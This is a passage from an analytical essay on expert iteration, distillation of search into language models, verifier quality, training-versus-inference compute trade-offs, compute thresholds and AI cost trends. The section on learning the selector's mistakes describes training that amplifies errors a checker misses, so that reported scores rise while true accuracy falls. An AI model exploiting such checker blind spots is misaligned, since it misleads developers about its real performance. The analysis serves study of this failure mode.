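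Removing the dead ends may also be a mistake. One participant warned that students can struggle to learn from edited reasoning, and Kaur and colleagues later found that training models to hesitate less could lower their accuracy. Gwern himself recommended in the same discussion that developers accept untidy reasoning at first. If only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, also requiring it to be tidy could leave nothing to train on. The developer can raise the standard once the model succeeds more often.

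### Where the feedback comes from

In the same discussion, another participant asked where the feedback would come from. A game of Go has a definite result, and a program can test simple software or check a formal proof, but there is no comparable way to tell whether a book summary is good. A model might therefore search for longer and return something worse. Gwern largely agreed, noting that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, could not cheat the rules of Go. He expected the o1 approach to level off because most tasks have no such standard.

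The participant also suspected that people had written the questions and answers used to train these models. In that case, the models might remain unable to solve problems far beyond what people could annotate, however much compute the developer used. This limit may not apply to mathematics, because experts or programs can check a proof that nobody knew beforehand.

Research published since the discussion supports parts of both arguments. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, concludes that self-improvement works best where the checker is most reliable. It ranks formal verifiers highest and a model's unaided judgement of its own work lowest. Training on self-generated data works for mathematics and code, as Gwern expected, but works less well where nobody can check the answers, as the reply predicted. The survey compares many different experiments,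 most of them only months old, so it can't isolate the effect of the checker. Chen, Wang and Qu also note that outsiders see only what the leading developers choose to publish, so Gwern's conjectures about private models remain largely untested.

### Language models over several rounds

*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) came close to reproducing AlphaGo Zero's cycle with a language model. One model proposes solution steps and writes Python code for each. A tree search explores different continuations and discards any step whose code fails to run. A second model, the *process preference model*, learns to score the steps.

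The search scores a step by adding 1 for each solution containing it that reaches the known answer and subtracting 1 for each that does not. A step that appears in seven correct solutions and three wrong ones therefore scores 4. Guan and colleagues found these scores too imprecise to distinguish an excellent step from a good one, so they trained the preference model only to rank the two highest-scoring steps above the two lowest.

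| Round | Model that wrote the solutions | How the search scored the steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A much larger DeepSeek model | Known answers |
| 2 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B after round 1 | Known answers |
| 3 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B after round 2 | Preference model's estimate, then known answers |
| 4 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B after round 3 | Preference model's estimate, then known answers |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B began at 58.8% on the MATH benchmark and reached 89.4% with eight search attempts per problem and 90.0% with 64. The last two figures measure the trained model together with its search and preference model, so they don't show how much training improved the model's single-answer accuracy.

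The larger DeepSeek model supplied the solutions for the first round, although the paper's abstract says the method works without distillation from superior models. Only Qwen2.5-Math-7B went through all four rounds. The three other final models learned from its fourth-round solutions and used its preference model. The score of one of them, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, rose from 51.2% to 87.8% with eight search attempts. That is a strong result for a small model, but it shows the value of a good teacher and search more than that of improving over several rounds.

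*AlphaMath Almost Zero* (2024) also combined tree search with repeated training, but its gains slowed. The search solved more of the hard training problems in each round. In round 3, the last, overall accuracy on the test problems rose slightly, but the gains were uneven and performance on easier problems fell.

*Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO* (2025) also updated the reward model between rounds, using new answers from the generating model, and then used it to train the generator again. The final version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.2 on five difficult mathematics tests, while three comparison models averaged between 47.0 and 48.8. Several rounds on a single graphics processor therefore matched the results of reinforcement learning. This is unsurprising because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is itself a version of the cycle with very short rounds.

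To train R1, DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning, collected and filtered the resulting model's answers, fine-tuned on them, and then ran reinforcement learning again. This is a published example of the pattern Gwern described, in which a reasoning model produces training data for its successor, although it covers only a few stages.

### Running out of useful problems

A problem contributes little once the model almost always solves it, and nothing if the model never does. For example, when reinforcement learning samples answers in groups of eight, it can use only the groups that contain both right and wrong answers. These make up 99% of groups at a success rate of 50%, but only 8% at a success rate of 1% or 99%. As training continues, more of the problems in a fixed collection approach one of these extremes.

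STaR stalled for this reason. Go is less vulnerable to the problem because a stronger network is also a stronger opponent for itself, which leads it to new positions. Language models need a supply of new problems instead. Guan and colleagues collected 747,000 problems from public sources. A model can also write its own problems, but the developer then needs a way to check the answers.

### Losing variety

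Suppose a model uses one method on 60% of its attempts and another on 40%. If each round squares their relative probabilities, as power sampling with α = 2 does, the second method's share falls to 31%, then 16%, then 4%. The model may perform better on problems that suit the first method, but the second will rarely appear in the next search. In one of the training runs that Yue and colleagues examined, pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell, so a later search with 256 samples per problem would have solved fewer problems.

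The choice of training target can preserve some variety. Anthony and colleagues trained one Hex network only on the move the search chose and another on the share of the search's visits that each move received. Both predicted the search's choice about equally well, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. It had also learned which alternatives were nearly as good, which helps later searches. AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search so that any move has a chance of being tried.

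### Learning the selector's mistakes

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct, 3% contain an error that the selector doesn't detect, and the other 67% contain errors that it does. The table shows what happens if each student copies the selected answers perfectly. The last column assumes that the selector gives its highest score to answers with the undetected error.

| Round | Correct, with a pass/fail filter | Hidden error, with a pass/fail filter | Hidden error, with best-of-4 |
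|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 3% | 3% |
| 1 | 91% | 9% | 11% |
| 2 | 91% | 9% | 39% |
| 3 | 91% | 9% | 86% |

With the filter, progress stops after one round because every answer now passes. The developer sees a success rate of 100%, although the true rate is 91%. With best-of-4, the model gets worse each round while its scores improve.

Real experiments show milder versions of this. Xu and colleagues found that a model's majority-vote accuracy on the training questions kept rising after an update had damaged the model. A third round of CANON brought no further gain. Guan and colleagues reduced the risk by always checking final answers against known results, even after they began using the preference model to score the steps. But this doesn't catch faulty reasoning that leads to the right answer, and code that runs without an error may still do the wrong calculation.

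### Reaching the student's limit

Gains can also stop while the search still finds better answers than the student, because the student can't reproduce them in a single attempt. This limit may partly explain why AlphaGo Zero is much weaker without search. Anthony and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on Atari games in which a network fell well short of the tree search it imitated, even after training on 800,000 of the search's moves. Their own Hex network matched its first teacher after training on half as many moves, so the limit depends on the task, the search and the network.

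In Go, Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same fixed set of games. Switching to a residual design, which makes very deep networks easier to train, made the resulting program more than 600 Elo points stronger. Using one network for both moves and values, instead of two, added about 600 more.

When a student model has reached its limit, a developer can train a larger one on the latest search results. As Gwern pointed out, expert iteration doesn't require the student to stay the same size. The stronger version of AlphaGo Zero had 40 residual blocks, the repeated units that make up the network, instead of 20. But it also trained for 40 days instead of three, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its improvement came from the larger network.

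## Where effective intelligence comes from

A student may still be a better choice than the search it learned from, even if it performs worse, because it uses less compute per answer. A comparison between them therefore has to include compute. A useful working definition of *effective intelligence* is what a system can do with a stated amount of compute per task, counting the model, its samples and its selector.

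The benefit of distillation depends heavily on the stated budget. The model in the opening example solved 20% of problems with one sample, and its student solved 60%. With sixteen samples and a perfect checker, the original model solves 97% and the student more than 99.9%. Distillation therefore adds 40 percentage points with one sample but only about three with sixteen. The unit matters too, because researchers measure budgets in tokens, arithmetic operations, dollars or a fraction of what a person would charge for the same work.

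### Four sources that multiply

A distilled model's ability may come from four sources. The original weights determine how likely the model is to write a good answer. The computation spent on search produces enough answers for a rare good one to turn up. The selector adds information about which answers are good. A stronger teacher can supply solutions the student would almost never write.

The percentage attributed to each source can depend on the order of the calculation. Suppose a weak model solves a problem 1% of the time and a better-trained one 20% of the time.

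| Model | One sample | Sixteen samples, random choice | Sixteen samples, perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1% | 1% | 15% |
| Better-trained | 20% | 20% | 97% |

Going from the top left to the bottom right gains 96 points. If we improve the weights first, they account for 19 of those points, or 20%. If we add search and the checker first, the weights account for the last 82 points, or 86%. Search adds nothing without the checker, and the checker adds nothing with only one sample to choose from. Each source makes the others more valuable, so no single set of percentages is correct.

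Changing one source while holding the others fixed is more informative, and several experiments described earlier did this. Sunkaraneni and colleagues gave a judge more information but kept the candidate repairs the same. Xu and colleagues replaced a model's own solutions with a larger model's and kept the rest of the recipe. Such an experiment measures what a source adds in one setting, and repeating it in other settings shows how much the contribution depends on the rest of the system.

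Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, varied both the starting weights and the information in the reward. They took checkpoints of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, from different points in its training and gave each one 500 steps of reinforcement learning on made-up arithmetic problems. Early in pre-training, rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by only 0.4 points on average. At the end of pre-training, the same kind of reward raised it by 79.5 points, from a start of 2.5%. The early model couldn't make use of the reward even though the checker was equally reliable both times.

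They then assigned rewards by coin toss, so the rewards carried no information about correctness. The average gain was 0.5 points for the early checkpoint and 4.3 at the end of pre-training. After another 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text, it was 26.8 points, although half of the eight runs produced most of that gain. Across twelve checkpoints from this later stage, the average change varied erratically, from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and it exceeded ten points at only three of them.

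In another experiment, two neighbouring checkpoints trained on identical answers with identical random rewards. The table gives the average change over 16 runs.

| Who wrote the training answers | Earlier checkpoint learns | Later checkpoint learns |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | +0.6 points | +4.5 points |
| Later checkpoint | +2.9 points | +13.7 points |

Changing only the learner adds 3.9 points, and changing only the answers adds 2.3. Changing both adds 13.1, about twice the sum of the separate gains, though individual runs varied widely. Current accuracy is also a poor predictor of the accuracy a model can reach with more training. Two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs after the same training with correct rewards. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that random rewards may only teach a model to write its answers more reliably, an effect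 similar to the gains from training on unchecked programs.

### How much information a selector provides

Choosing one of n answers conveys at most log₂ n bits, so a choice among sixteen conveys at most four bits. If a checker accepts one answer in a thousand, each acceptance conveys about ten bits (log₂ 1,000). Each rejection conveys only about 0.0014 bits, because it was almost certain in advance.

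For n = 1,000, the earlier formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n gives a similar figure of 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits. This is below ten bits because the best of a thousand samples need not be a one-in-a-thousand answer.

Ten bits can be enough to get a correct page of mathematics because the model writes the page and the checker only selects it. Specifying the random typist's 20-character answer takes 98 bits. If a language model writes that answer once in a thousand samples, its weights supply the equivalent of 88 of those bits, and the checker supplies the last ten. Those ten bits raise a user's accuracy from 0.1%, the result of picking a sample at random, to 100%.

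Bits don't measure usefulness, either. If two answers are equally likely and one is right, one bit raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, but a bit used to choose between two spellings of a variable name doesn't improve accuracy.

Search itself adds no outside information, but its computation can still help a great deal. Mao and colleagues point out that a mathematics problem with a unique answer already determines that answer, so the model lacks the ability to work it out rather than the necessary information. The selector's few bits of information direct the computation towards the answers worth keeping.

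A pass/fail check cannot give a model content it has no practical way of generating. A random ten-digit telephone number contains about 33 bits of information. A model that doesn't know the number would need five billion guesses on average to find it with a pass/fail check, while a teacher can write it in one line. The same applies to an unfamiliar definition or a method whose steps the model almost never combines.

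Marking sixteen answers to each of 10,000 problems as right or wrong provides at most 160,000 bits of information. If a teacher instead writes one 1,000-token solution per problem, and each token carries an average of half a bit that the student could not predict, the solutions provide five million bits, about 30 times as many. Much of that information will concern wording rather than mathematics, which is one reason students can copy a teacher's style without its skill.

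The contrast is larger when the model must write a long answer before it gets feedback. Next-token prediction gives feedback on every token, while a simple pass/fail reward gives it once per answer. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies AI scaling, estimates in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that moving from next-token prediction to reinforcement learning cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. But most of what a model learns from predicting web text has no bearing on a given mathematics problem, so the ratio doesn't measure how much more useful pre-training is.

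### Trading training for search in Hex

Training and search can partly substitute for each other, and board games let researchers measure this trade-off cleanly. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used AlphaZero to train about 200 networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones then had saved copies of the networks play on the largest board, with searches of 1 to 512 positions per move.

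For each tenfold increase in training compute, a player could search about 15 times less and remain equally strong, until the search was down to a single position.

Whether the extra training is worthwhile depends on how many games the network will play. Ten times as much training adds nine times the compute of the original run and removes 14/15 of the search. It therefore reduces total compute once the search in all future games would otherwise use more than about 9.6 times the compute of the original training run. This is the same break-even calculation as for distillation, with a longer training run in place of a student.

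Jones had expected that improving play through search would take much less compute than improving it through training. Jones suggests the two rates are so close because search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve the network's moves in every position it might meet.

Jones also found that a player with twice the training compute of its opponent won about two thirds of the time. The odds are the same in a lottery where the highest random number wins and one player draws twice as many numbers as the other. This closely resembles best-of-n, but Jones regards the resemblance as possibly a coincidence. Hex also has exact rules and a definite winner, so the search doesn't depend on a checker that may be wrong. The trade-off between training and search compute could be quite different for language models.

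### Ord's rule of thumb

Ord used Jones's result and a 2023 study of other systems in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). *Inference* means running a trained model, and an *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten. The rule of thumb is

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

By this rule, 100 times as much inference compute is worth about 25 times as much pre-training (10^1.4). Jones's rate for Hex corresponds to a factor of 0.85 instead of 0.7.

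Ord's main concern was regulation. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used 10²⁶. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations falls below both thresholds. If its users increased inference by a factor of 10,000, the rule would put it at about 10^26.8, above both. A threshold based on training compute is therefore inaccurate for models that rely on search during use. Including inference in the threshold would cause another problem, because a model's status would then depend on how each customer ran it. Ord suggests a lower threshold for models trained to benefit from large amounts of inference, but thinks this would complicate the rules.

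The rule sets no upper limit, but Ord noted that many search methods of the time reached plateaus that extra inference could not lift. He added that developers were quickly improving on this, and that OpenAI's o3 had already made use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, looked for plateaus in published benchmark results. In every period the study covers, scores levelled off after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any token budget. These results make a jump from 10²⁴ to nearly 10²⁷ operations less plausible, although the number of tokens that can be used before scores level off has generally grown over time.

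Ruiloba Portilla also estimated the exchange rate. To score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. The study describes this as a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would match Ord's 0.7 almost exactly. But the ratio of the two token counts is 14.4, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, which is closer to Jones's figure. Neither match means much, because models trained with less compute tend to be smaller, so their tokens often take less compute to generate, and the comparison mixes models from different developers and dates.

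A comparison of two models that OpenAI released together is better controlled. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, used about nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. On tau2-bench, a test of using tools in customer service, the smaller model gained more. How much a token helps evidently depends on the weights and the task, so a single factor like 0.7 is at best an average.

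### How much of the gain came from longer answers

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to separate two effects of reinforcement learning on reasoning. Training may make a model better at a given answer length, and it may also teach the model to use longer answers well. Longer answers cost more every time someone uses the model.

Ord used measurements by the research group Epoch AI of Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model from Anthropic, at several limits on how long it could think. The method has three steps:

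1. Plot the reasoning model's scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote and draw a line through them.
2. Find how far the model from before reasoning training falls below that line. This is the gain at equal length.
3. Count the rest of the improvement, up to the reasoning model's best score, as the gain from longer answers.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
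|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Practice version of AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens. Epoch AI researchers had earlier compared the original model with Sonnet 3.7 with its thinking mode off, and attributed about half of the gain to training. Even with thinking off, Sonnet 3.7's answers were about twice as long as the original model's, a difference that Ord's method corrects for.

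Anthropic has not said which model Sonnet 3.7 started from. Ord assumed it was the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5. If Anthropic started from a better model, some of the gain at equal length came from that earlier improvement, and reasoning training contributed even less of that gain. The straight line is also an approximation, since scores can't go above 100% or below zero. Ord tried curves that respect these limits and still found that longer answers contributed more.

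The percentages depend on the order of the calculation, as in the example with the weak model. Ord adds the training first and the extra tokens second. Suppose instead that the original model had first used 30 times as many tokens by voting over 30 answers, which raised its MATH score by six points. Training would then account for the other 28 points, or 82% of the gain, even though the starting and final scores would be the same. The long answers helped only because training had taught the model how to use them.

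Ord's split is still the right one for a user with a fixed budget. Sonnet 3.7's advantage on these tests was only four to nine points at the original model's cost per question, but much larger at 30 times that cost. With a perfect checker and a very large number of samples, the advantage might reverse, since Yue and colleagues found base models overtaking their trained versions.

### Turning search costs into cheaper models

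Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that developers don't have to keep paying for longer answers, even if those answers account for most of the gain. Distillation turns part of the cost of search into a one-off training cost, and developers can also train later models to reason more briefly.

On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% accuracy in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same accuracy with about five million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, equivalent to about fivefold in a year. Epoch AI's very rough estimate of the general trend is a five- to tenfold drop a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

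This comparison doesn't isolate distillation, because better training methods, more efficient software and cheaper chips also lower costs, and outsiders don't know how OpenAI trained GPT-5.2. Epoch AI adds that there may be a size below which models can't become generally capable, and that distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses. Both would mean that costs are falling more slowly than the benchmarks suggest.

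Ord and Epoch AI also disagree about how much further reinforcement learning can raise performance. Ord used two charts that OpenAI published with o1 to estimate that matching the effect of 100 times more inference takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and that the estimate relies on only a few data points. In a smaller-scale study, each tenfold increase in compute improved performance more than twice as much with a newer training algorithm as with GRPO. If leading developers have made similar progress, Ord's ratio is out of date.

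### Larger tasks and the cost of human work

A rising cost per task may also mean that models are taking on larger tasks, as Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. If an AI system costs $3 to run on a task that would cost $100 in human labour, and its successor costs $30 to run on a task that would cost $1,000, the cost per task has risen tenfold but is still 3% of the human cost. Greenblatt would attribute progress to inference only when this percentage rises. On this view, progress through larger tasks can continue for a long time, while progress through inference ends when AI becomes as expensive as people.

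The argument applies to AI agents, which complete longer tasks each year. It does not explain Ord's October figures, because Sonnet 3.7 and its predecessor answered the same questions.

Ord considered agents separately in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, using data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on tasks of known length. METR reports each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Ord found some evidence that the cost per hour of human work replaced was rising for the best models. But in a later analysis of METR's data, successful attempts at tasks near each model's time horizon typically cost about 3% of what a person would have charged, and this percentage did not increase from older models to newer ones. When the analysis excluded successes that cost more than 1/32 of the human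 price, time horizons still doubled about every three months.

Ord divided the spending limit a model needed to reach its time horizon by the length of that horizon. According to the later analysis, this overstates the cost because the limit has to be high enough for the longest and most expensive tasks. GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but under Ord's method the model needs a limit of more than $10 to reach a time horizon in that range.

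The 3% figure covers only successful attempts, which may be the cheaper ones, and relies on estimated token prices. Including failed attempts raised the cost for some reasoning models, though it didn't create an upward trend. The figure also leaves out the cost of the selector. If half of all attempts fail and every attempt costs 3%, each success costs 6% on average. If a person also spends 20% of the task's normal time checking each attempt, the total rises to 46%. A reliable automatic test would bring it back close to 6%.

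### What happened to prices

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) combines Epoch AI's benchmark results with the prices companies charged between April 2024 and November 2025. It compares the cost of running a whole benchmark, so a model with cheap tokens could still count as expensive if its answers were very long.

The price of reaching a fixed score fell about five- to tenfold a year. The estimate for software repairs on SWE-bench Verified comes from only 13 data points and is compatible with no fall. Gundlach and colleagues also looked at open models, whose prices face strong competition. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attributed a threefold annual fall in price to better methods. These methods include distillation, but they didn't measure its effect separately.

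Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose three- to eighteenfold a year. The two trends are compatible because if the price of a given amount of computation falls tenfold while a record score requires a hundred times as much computation, the cost of achieving the record rises tenfold. Greenblatt's argument about larger tasks doesn't account for this increase, because the questions on each benchmark stayed the same and a person would have charged the same to answer them.

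Gundlach and colleagues also measured how quickly scores improved over time, with and without adjusting for price. The table shows how much the adjustment reduced the rate of improvement. "Best value" means models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, and "record" means the highest-scoring models at each date.

| Test | All models | Best value | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 39% | 48% | no change |
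| AIME | 23% | 15% | rose by 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2% | 19% | 23% |

The record column uses only five to seven models per test, too few to rely on. In the larger samples, higher spending accounts for a large part of the progress on GPQA-Diamond but a smaller part on AIME. Ord's estimates have the opposite pattern, with longer answers contributing the most on AIME.

Ord compared one reasoning model with its presumed predecessor, whereas Gundlach and colleagues followed many models over a year and a half. An ability could first appear in long, expensive answers and then become cheap. Results on AIME provide some evidence of this, since models costing $0.10 to test reached about the score that models costing $1.00 had reached three months earlier. Distillation could explain this drop in cost, but so could the other sources of lower prices.

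### Disagreements about facts and about definitions

Some of these disputes would remain even if every developer published its data. Ord attributes a gain to longer answers when the model has to write more to achieve it. Someone else could agree with him about every score and cost but attribute the same gain to training, because the original model could not have used the extra length. Greenblatt and Ord also mean different things by "inference scaling" when a system spends more on a larger task.

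Other disputes are factual. Better records of spending on each attempt, including failures and checking, would show whether the best agents' costs are rising relative to human costs. How fast prices fall is also a factual question, though the answer depends on which tests are used. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of reaching a given score on a combined index fell by a median of 73-fold a year, far more than the five- to tenfold fall estimated by Gundlach and colleagues. One unusually expensive early model, o1, distorted part of Ruiloba Portilla's calculation.

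The biggest uncertainty is how much of the fall in prices comes from distilling search. To measure this, a developer would have to train copies of one base model with different amounts of reinforcement learning and test each copy at several token limits. They would then train students of different sizes on the best solutions and test them at the same limits. Developers have the models for this experiment, but outsiders usually don't even know which base model a released reasoning model came from.
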